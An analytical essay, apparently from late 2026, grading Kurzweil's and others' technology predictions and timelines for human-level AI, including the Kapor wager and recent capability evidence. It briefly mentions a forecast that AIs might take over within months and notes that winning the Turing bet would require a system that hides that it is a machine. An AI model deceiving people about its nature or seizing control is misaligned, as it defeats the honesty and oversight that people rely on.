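In a rival version, he was right about what would happen but expected it to happen twice as fast as it does. The ten years he allowed for the first chapter's predictions then become twenty, which moves them from 2009 to 2019. The first version gives the same date, so these predictions cannot be used to choose between the two. The twenty years he allowed for the second chapter's predictions become forty, which gives 2039. His forecast that machines would pass the Turing test by 2029 moves to 2039 in the first version and 2059 in the rival one.

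One reader of Armstrong's results gave the first version a 15% probability and the second 25%. Armstrong doubted that any single delay would fit, and expected some predictions to be right, some premature and some just wrong.

By late 2026 there is enough evidence to check this on individual items:

| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | 2009 | True for years, thanks to touchscreen phones |
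| People commonly use telephones that translate | 2009 | Built into many new phones |
| Unmanned aircraft dominate warfare | 2009 | Largely true of the war in Ukraine |
| People begin to have relationships with automated personalities | 2019 | True |
| People routinely wear three-dimensional displays in glasses or contact lenses | 2019 | On sale, but few people wear them |
| A fully convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available | 2019 | False |
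| Nanotube circuits are prevalent | 2019 | False |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced rotating disks | 2019 | False, since data centres still buy hard disks |
| The expected lifespan is over 100 | 2019 | False, at about 79 years in the United States in 2024 |

The delays vary widely. In 2010 Kurzweil and his critics argued about whether a camera or a music player counted as a portable computer without a keyboard, but within a few years smartphones clearly did. Translation took longer. Samsung began selling phones that translate calls as people speak in January 2024, and Apple followed in 2025, about fifteen years after Kurzweil's date. Drones were similarly late. Small, cheap ones now cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, though most are bigger than a small bird.

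Kurzweil wrote that people would be starting to use automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers, and the prediction came true only a few years late. By the mid-2020s, millions of people were talking to chatbots designed for company. This is among the best forecasts in the chapter because it was specific and would have sounded odd to most readers in 1999.

Kurzweil also predicted that life expectancy would reach 100. For that to happen in the United States by 2029, it would have to rise by 21 years in five. Allowing twice as long for the prediction extends the deadline to 2039, which still requires a gain of 1.4 years every year. Luu estimates that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year when Kurzweil was writing. At that pace, reaching 100 would take about a century.

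Kurzweil has kept postponing his date for progress in longevity. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, as Luu notes, he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years after his original deadline.

His hardware prediction for the same period is running late by an amount between these extremes. If hardware keeps improving at the rates Epoch AI has measured, a $1,000 graphics card would match his estimate of the brain's computing power eleven to seventeen years later than he predicted.

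So no single delay fits all the predictions, and Armstrong's expectation looks right. Some predictions were a few years early and some about fifteen, while others describe things that nobody is close to making. In 2019, a reader who made every date ten years later would have improved the forecasts about language and companionship, but not those about lifespan or nanotubes.

Kurzweil's total score will probably rise over time. Armstrong observed that many of the predictions are "once true, always true". People rarely stop using a device once it has been invented and adopted, so such a prediction can go from false to true but rarely back.

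The exceptions include Kurzweil's predictions that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place at a distance. Both were false that year, became true for many people in 2020 because of the pandemic, and then largely stopped being true when offices and schools reopened. The technology had been good enough for years, but people preferred to meet in person.

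For the rest, a rising score is weak evidence that Kurzweil was merely early. Suppose that each prediction that failed in 2019 had a 5% chance of coming true each year, regardless of the date he named. After ten years, about 40% of them would come true, and his score would rise from 24% to about 51%. The same would happen to anyone who made a long list of inventions that people wanted and were already trying to build.

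A fair test would look at how the delays cluster. If Kurzweil was ten years early, most of the predictions that failed in 2019 should come true close to 2029, and few should remain unfulfilled in 2035. Armstrong suggested grading the chapter again in 2029 and 2039, which would test both versions of the hypothesis. It would help if some of the same volunteers took part and agreed on the meanings of "computer" and "common" before they started.

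## How do the dates for human-level machines stand in late 2026?

Most of the dates that Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil gave for human-level machines still lie ahead. Vinge's range ends in 2030, and Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. Only Moravec's predictions for robots are already well behind schedule.

### What each date requires

Besides the window that ends in 2030, Vinge's 1993 essay contains an earlier deadline, which passed in 2023. *How’s that Singularity coming along?* quotes the essay's opening, where he wrote that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence".

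The earlier deadline is hard to check because nobody can be sure that people have the means to build something until they have built it. If somebody creates a superhuman machine in 2029 with the computers and methods of 2023, Vinge will have been right about both the deadline and the window. The window is a better test, although he never said how broad the machine's superiority had to be. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people in every intellectual activity, and no machine does that in 2026.

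In Moravec's timetable, the general-purpose robots of 2020 would learn from experience, and those of 2030 would rehearse tasks in simulation. Roboticists now use both techniques, so the methods are roughly on time, but the products are late. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers do one chore each. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid for the home, but planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

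Moravec also got the order of abilities wrong. He put abstract reasoning in the last generation of robots, around 2040, but language models were writing essays and computer programs before anyone could buy a robot that could dust. He had noticed the reason himself in *Mind Children*, where he pointed out that it is easier to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

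Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years given human-level AI about an even chance of arriving by 2028. He also co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which is more guarded. It is "highly uncertain" about timing but finds it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. The paper mainly considers systems that would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Legg's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it gives about the same odds to human-level AI not arriving by 2028.

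Kurzweil set a high standard for 2029. He wrote in his 2005 book, as quoted by AI Impacts, that passing the Turing test would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans", so a chatbot that fools people for a few minutes would not meet that standard.

| Forecast | What would count as success | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 2020 | General-purpose robots on sale that learn from experience | Missed |
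| Legg, about 2028 (even chance) | AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | A machine that passes a demanding Turing test | Open |
| Vinge, 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open |
| Moravec, 2030 | General-purpose robots on sale that rehearse tasks in simulation | Open, but the earlier generations are missing |
| Moravec, 2040 | Robots that match human intelligence | Open |
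| Kurzweil, 2045 | New computers with a billion times the power of all human brains | Open, but prices are falling far too slowly |

### The Kapor wager

Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is the easiest to judge because he has bet money on it. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass by 2029. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group; if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. According to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, it was the foundation's largest until Warren Buffett made one about hedge funds.

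Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third person, or their stand-ins, chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three humans by text, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours per trial. All the contestants may invent their life stories, but neither the human contestants nor the judges may use machine intelligence.

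At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human. The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

A computer that the judges could not tell from a person would still often fail the ranking condition. The judges would be ranking the contestants at random, so the computer would have the same chance as anyone else of finishing in the top two. Even with ties counted in its favour, it would meet the condition in only about 56% of trials.

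Each session has at least three trials, and Kurzweil's rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. At those odds, a perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one trial in three, 59% of at least two, and 18% of all three. (These figures assume that each judge takes only the lowest-ranked contestant for the machine, which makes the other condition irrelevant.) The committee could therefore decide the bet by choosing the number of passes required when it writes the detailed rules.

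Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, accepted that a machine might win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test. But he argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, senses and feelings is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. In his view, a machine that had read a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and a clever judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human life.

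Kurzweil relied on the same trends in hardware and brain scanning as in his books. He added that a machine with basic language skills could quickly read all human literature and millions of websites. He answered the point about bodies in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, saying that machines would have them too, both real and virtual.

Kapor's argument looks weaker than it did in 2002. Chatbots have no bodies, yet they can write convincingly about toothache or a first kiss, because people have written so much about both. His doubt that a machine could get through a long interview with a clever judge is harder to dismiss. Such a judge might refer back to a joke from an hour earlier, or check whether a contestant's invented childhood still made sense, instead of asking what toothache is like.

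The bet remains open. Any committee member who raises the money can call for a session before 2029, though the foundation need not hold more than two early sessions. In November 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, put the chance of a computer passing in time at 52% in one market and 55% in another (*Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists both).

### Shorter Turing tests

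People have announced passes of the Turing test before, under easier conditions. In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London said that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after fooling a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and published the transcript. He refused to claim he had won the bet and expected a long period of dubious claims, much as he had predicted in 1990.

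In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a better-designed test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 284 people, some of them students and the rest through a website for paid research participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

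Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular sort of young, internet-savvy person. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the same instructions. The two programs included for comparison were GPT-4o without the instructions, which scored 21%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which scored 23%.

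GPT-4.5 scored only 36% without those instructions, so the result depended heavily on the role it played. A role is much easier to keep up for five minutes than for two hours. The judges were also ordinary volunteers, whereas Kapor can help choose judges who know how to recognize these systems. Jones and Bergen showed that a machine can pass the kind of short test Turing described, but their result is weak evidence about who will win the wager.

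People disagree even about what the shorter tests mean. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who think they haven't passed. Many researchers have lost interest in the question. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), which introduces an article in *Science*, notes that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed replacing it with a "Turing-AGI Test" in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026).

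AI companies usually train their chatbots to admit that they are machines, but a system would have to hide this and many of its abilities to pass the test. If nobody chooses to build such a system, Kapor could win the bet even though building one was within reach.

### Kurzweil since 2024

Kurzweil kept both of his dates, 2029 and 2045, in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, according to Mediafax. He expects simulations of particular people, with their memories and personalities, by the end of this decade, and tiny robots that enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s. He told The Guardian that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

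Nobody is close to making such robots, so the merger with machines looks much less likely to happen on his timetable than the arrival of human-level machines.

Kurzweil sees recent AI as support for his method. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851*, he said that language models emerged "because of the exponential gains in computation", and called computation a necessary capability. That is fair but incomplete, because bigger budgets contributed more to those gains than the falling prices he had forecast.

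### The evidence of 2026

How close machines are to doing a person's job depends on what is measured. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It put that length at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. The latest models exceed the range that the current tasks can measure well, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

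In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that people have read too much into this trend. He compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the tasks AI completes in real research are far shorter than the trend suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the gap to the way people build benchmarks, which need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work seldom consists of such tasks.

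METR itself then published evidence for the other side on 5 November, in an assessment of AI research at Anthropic, where progress had sped up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that perhaps 80% of it was due to AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the passage but warns that the assessment relies on data that outsiders can't see and on Anthropic's own measure of capability.

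Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail than OpenAI, so the disagreement may come partly from looking at different companies.

Mathematics has produced the most dramatic results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by late 2026 one had reportedly taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same to happen there. In late November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, to 76,000.

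If the results hold up, machines have surpassed nearly all human experts in mathematics, which people have long regarded as a peak of intelligence. But a computer can check a formal proof, so mathematics is the kind of tidy task that Naam says benchmarks favour. By contrast, an AI researcher may have to wait weeks for an experiment and then argue with colleagues about what it means.

Even AI that does research well might not set off an intelligence explosion. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Their data from AI support the objection Hanson made in 1998. This objection also bears more on runaway growth than on the dates for human-level machines.

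### How the forecasts have moved

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the next century, partly because people are forecasting different things.

| Who | What | When they said it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in a survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2022 | 2060 |
| AI researchers in a survey | The same | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers in a survey | Full automation of labour | 2023 | 2116 |
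| Metaculus, a forecasting site | "Weakly general" AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Fully autonomous programming | April 2025 | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | The same | Around the start of 2026 | Early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project | Start of an intelligence explosion | November 2026 | 2027 |

The survey results that Sarma and colleagues report are medians. In a single year, the researchers' date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, which is 18 years after Kurzweil's 2029. They answered in 2023, before most of the progress described above, so they may now believe something different. The 2047 date is also an imprecise measure of what they believed then, because wording the same question differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The same survey puts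 full automation of labour 69 years later, partly because employers would also have to adopt the machines.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecast later and then earlier again. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion. The group called 2027 its most likely date for fully autonomous programming, though some members expected it later. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the group then moved that date to the early 2030s, with superintelligence around 2034, because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) notes that by 15 November 2026 the group again expected an intelligence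 explosion to start in 2027.

An estimate that moves several years later and then back again in less than two years can't be reliable to within a year or two, whichever version turns out to be right. Forecasters should still change their estimates when the evidence changes.

Others reacted to METR's November assessment in similar ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow the work down. He also complains that many of these revisions came late, since the AI companies had been describing the same pace for months. The most extreme reaction he reports came from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

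Kurzweil's 2029 looked extreme to most AI researchers when he chose it. It is now later than some serious forecasts and earlier than others.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin has been sceptical for longer than most. Reviewing Kurzweil's book in *Singularity draft review* (October 2005), he noted that it had taken six weeks to reach him by post, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. Computers and communications had improved extremely fast, but he thought technical progress had become very slow almost everywhere else. The average American, for example, was spending more time in the car than a generation earlier.

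A recent version of the argument uses infant mortality. deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, points out that about 100 in every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 now. Most of the improvement came before the digital age. The measure is slightly unfair, because a rate of 20 can't fall by another 80, but progress in transport has no such limit.

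Quiggin took Moore's law more seriously than the rest of Kurzweil's book. He wrote that there was no noticeable slowdown in computing, just as the price-performance of ordinary processors was beginning to improve more slowly. He asked what cheap computing would do to the whole economy, and thought the answer depended on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If computing becomes 1% cheaper and people buy 2% more of it, the elasticity is two. As the price falls, total spending on computing rises if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

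The table shows how spending changes if computing becomes about 1,000 times cheaper (ten halvings of the price) and the elasticity stays constant.

| Elasticity | Spending on computing afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/32 of the original |
| 0.9 | Half |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | Double |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much |

If the elasticity is 0.5, computing becomes almost free and stops mattering to growth, which then depends on the slow parts of the economy. If it is 1.5, computing soon makes up most of the economy, which then grows at the pace of computing. Growth stays at the usual rate of about 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one, so Quiggin called the result a knife-edge. He suggested that the elasticity might stay near one because, in problems like weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last, so even very cheap computing brings only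 steady progress.

In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a bit greater than one. He wasn't convinced that the Singularity was near and thought it best to treat it as science fiction. But he wouldn't rule out a great acceleration, and he thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

Quiggin reprinted the review twice in late 2026. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), published on 19 October, added the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". His new introduction gives no calculation for the twenty years, so it is the kind of date that Charles Platt complained about to Vinge. The economic argument has held up better than the subtitle. Quiggin applied it to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), published on 29 November. He argued that if superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow fast enough to take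 over the economy. Otherwise, AI will transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others much as they were, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres.

He found the less dramatic outcome "a bit more plausible", citing a chart that showed spending on AI services levelling off, but added that nobody could tell for sure. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales suggest the opposite. Purchases of computing power rose 40-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, which would imply an elasticity of about four. But the buyers were mostly companies building data centres in the hope of future customers, so this estimate reflects their optimism as well as the effect of lower prices.

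## Did other long-range technology forecasts do better?

Some scored higher than Kurzweil's. Researchers who graded other collections of technology forecasts judged between 14% and 76% of them correct, while Kurzweil's independent graders judged between 7% and 42% of his correct. Much of this spread comes from differences in the grading rules. Two of the studies found that forecasts about information technology came true more often than forecasts about anything else.

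### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed technical innovations they expected by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked which had arrived. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in all other fields. Albright suggested that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

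*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. Kurzweil's scores fell similarly between his chapters on 2009 and 2019. The study excluded forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead as outliers because there were so few, so the 14% figure does not cover forecasts as long-range as Moravec's for the 2020s or Kurzweil's for 2029.

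Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, summarise both studies and add one of their own. They searched for works from the 1990s that described the weapons and equipment of 2020, and chose five, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided", from these sources. Ten senior US Army scientists then graded the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true").

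The average was 76%. The 38 statements about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 87%, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 65%. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Forecasts about sensors did best, at 95%, and those about weapons fired at visible targets did worst, at 50%.

The weapons score partly reflects how the list was compiled, since its nine statements include two contradictory pairs. In one pair, the first statement is that combat aircraft will use lasers to shoot down other aircraft, and the second is that no aircraft or ground vehicle will carry laser weapons. The other pair conflicts in the same way over electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair can be true, so this category could not have reached 80%.

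### Why the scores are hard to compare

The two studies counted different things as success, so their results don't show that military forecasters were five times as accurate as the people Fye and colleagues studied.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Made in 1967 for 2000 | The innovation had arrived by 2000 | About 80% in computing and communication, under 50% elsewhere |
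| Fye and colleagues | Each named a year | The event happened close enough to that year | 38% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | Made in the 1990s, nearly all for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction. If somebody predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2020, it had to arrive between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti would have accepted any date up to 2020. If the technology arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail Fye's test and pass Kott and Perconti's, and if it arrived in 2025, the results would be reversed. With no tolerance, a forecast can fail by a few days. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event that somebody expects by 7 July but happens on 14 July.

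The studies also differ on whether a technology only has to exist, or has to be in use, for a forecast to count as correct. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if a system had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. They chose this rule because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, which depends on politics as much as on technology. Under the same rule, Kurzweil's forecast of glasses that project images into the eye would have counted as correct by 2010, because some military units had them. Forecasts in William Halal's TechCast project face a much harder test, because they are about when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries.

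*Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of past predictions, rates futurists as far better at judging what is technically feasible than at judging when it will come or how it will change society. This is one writer's impression, not a count, but if it is right, a study that checks only whether a predicted technology exists will overrate forecasters.

Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to grade, such as a "growing role of information", and whole books that gave too few technical details. Vague forecasts are often hard to get wrong, so leaving them out may have lowered the score. But writers who can describe a weapon precisely may also know more about it, which may have raised the score. Kott and Perconti also removed the writers' caveats. If someone wrote that a technology might exist by 2020, provided research went well, the graders saw only the claim that it would exist.

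They also acknowledged that nobody had counted the important technologies the forecasters failed to mention, though an army can lose a war because of one such technology.

A forecasting score is easier to interpret when compared with chance. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next thirty years, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. It was right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about once in twenty attempts, so the panel's result was probably not just luck. The 81 military forecasts can't be compared with chance in this way, because nobody knows how many plausible weapons the forecasters could have named.

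### Futurists and insiders

Luu's 7% for Kurzweil comes from a longer comparison of futurists. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people whose results he already knew, and graded those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to assess. All of them did badly. He then added some people he remembered as having been right.

| Forecaster | Luu's grade | What the forecaster relied on, in Luu's view |
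|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Rapid progress in quantum technology, computing and biotechnology |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | Existing trends, with less exaggeration than most |
| Gerard O'Neill, physicist | About 0%, from few predictions | Doing the opposite of earlier futurists |
| Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock* | Mostly too vague to grade | Exponential growth |
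| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% | Detailed knowledge of his own industry |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% of 23 bets | Betting against other people's rash claims |

Luu associates success with knowing a subject in detail and studying one's own mistakes. Yegge, for instance, thought readers had graded him too generously. Luu also admires internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that correctly predicted the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. He didn't score them because they gave no dates.

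The futurists he graded tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything. Toffler invited readers to extend the rise in travel speeds, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, just as that trend was about to stop. Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that telephone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead. A forecaster who predicts prices correctly can still be wrong about what people will do with the cheaper product, which is a problem for any forecast that starts from what 1,000 dollars will buy.

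Luu's advice is sensible, but his comparison is weak evidence for it. He acknowledges that he chose the successful forecasters because he remembered their successes. Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, while most of O'Neill's predictions were for 2081. Caplan's record shows good judgement about which bets to accept more than an ability to foresee change. For example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won because the United Kingdom did not leave until the end of January 2020.

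### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky was more generous to futurists. He wanted to know whether people could say anything useful about events decades away, because he thought advanced AI might make this century the most important in history. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (June 2022), he discussed a study he had commissioned from Arb Research, a small consultancy. It covered Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy, so choosing them avoided the usual bias towards successful forecasters.

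Arb's researchers collected about a third of the three men's non-fiction, searched it for predictions and graded them with help from contractors. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The table covers predictions with horizons of at least thirty years. Most had no date, so Arb assigned each undated prediction the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones.

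| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let someone do business from Bali as easily as from London, but also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein got only one of his 17 boldest gradable predictions right.

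Arb's graders also rated how bold each prediction had been. Surprisingly, Clarke did better on the bold ones (58%) than overall (47%). Perhaps he had unusual insight, but hindsight may also have skewed the graders' ratings of boldness.

Karnofsky saw a recurring pattern of people getting 40% to 50% of their interesting long-range predictions right but stating them far too confidently. Kahn and Wiener fit this pattern, with about 45% right overall. He argued that if three novelists could do that well in casual essays, forecasters who spend thousands of hours on evidence about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

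Luu thinks this case depends on generous scoring at every step. Arb's headline percentages leave out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. Some of the predictions marked right say only that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend will continue. One is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and Luu can't find a prediction in it.

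He also objects to Karnofsky's use of Armstrong's study of Kurzweil. The 12% figure for predictions rated true is a share of all the individual grades. When Luu averaged the grades for each of the 105 statements, only three came out as "true" to the nearest grade. Averaging is a harsh test, though, because a statement that eight out of ten graders call true and two call false rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also lowers the share rated plainly false, from 52% of the grades to about 30% of the statements.

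Finally, he disputes the claim that today's forecasters have better methods. In Cotra's biological anchors model, he writes, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% if computing never gets cheaper to 88% if it becomes free and unlimited. The answer therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how much cheaper chips will get, which he says came from someone without deep expertise in chips.

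Luu and Karnofsky disagree less about the historical record than their titles and tone suggest. Luu accepts that the science-fiction writers still score well above his futurists after he counts near misses against them, and Karnofsky accepts that nobody has a benchmark for how many predictions a good forecaster should get right. Luu's objection to the modern methods is more damaging, because Asimov's correct prediction about the telephone doesn't make a forecast about AI more credible if that forecast rests on a different kind of reasoning.

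The individual grades are also open to dispute. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that the grader had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". The first person went into orbit twelve years after Heinlein wrote this. Presumably the grader thought he meant travel for ordinary passengers.

A later experiment gives a rough idea of how often graders differ. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Ten of them matched predictions on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. The sample is small, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so two independent graders might agree less often.

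### Dates for human-level AI

Nobody can yet grade most forecasts of human-level AI, but researchers can check whether the dates seem to reflect knowledge or habit. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 therefore becomes 2017, 24 years after his essay. This method makes forecasts easy to compare, but it discards the uncertainty that a careful forecaster expressed.

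The resulting dates often differed by fifty years, but there was a cluster 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 put human-level AI in that range, as did 13 of the other 33. Such a date is near enough to make a predictor's work seem important and far enough away that being wrong probably won't embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

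Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had expected experts to do poorly at predicting human-level AI. People develop reliable judgement when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. Many forecasters also assumed that AI would follow from steady work, such as making faster chips, without showing that it needed no new insight. Progress through steady work is fairly easy to predict, but new insights are harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when somebody will solve a famous problem.

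The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached their date, in which "expert authority" meant relying on expert opinion instead of an explicit argument. The number of predictions with that label, 62, matched the paper's count of experts exactly. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared both with and without the label, because they had argued for a date in one place and asserted one without argument in another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

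AI Impacts also removed duplicates and sorted the forecasters by occupation. In the corrected data, people who worked specifically on human-level AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and futurists were about as optimistic as these specialists. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the specialists' earlier dates don't show that they knew more.

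A similar bias may explain part of the cluster. People who publish a date have usually decided that the subject is urgent, while surveys also reach researchers who would never have volunteered one. In the surveys that Zhang and colleagues compare, AI researchers together predicted an even chance of human-level machines by 2058 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2019 survey, about forty years ahead each time. The 95 dates were also a small share of published predictions, since AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public ones by 2018.

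Armstrong and Sotala also compared the collection with 15 predictions that had already failed, and found that the failed predictions had looked a similar distance ahead. They took this as a sign that newer forecasters might be repeating old errors. But a correct forecast and a wrong one can both place an event twenty years away, so the similarity doesn't show whether a new forecast is wrong.

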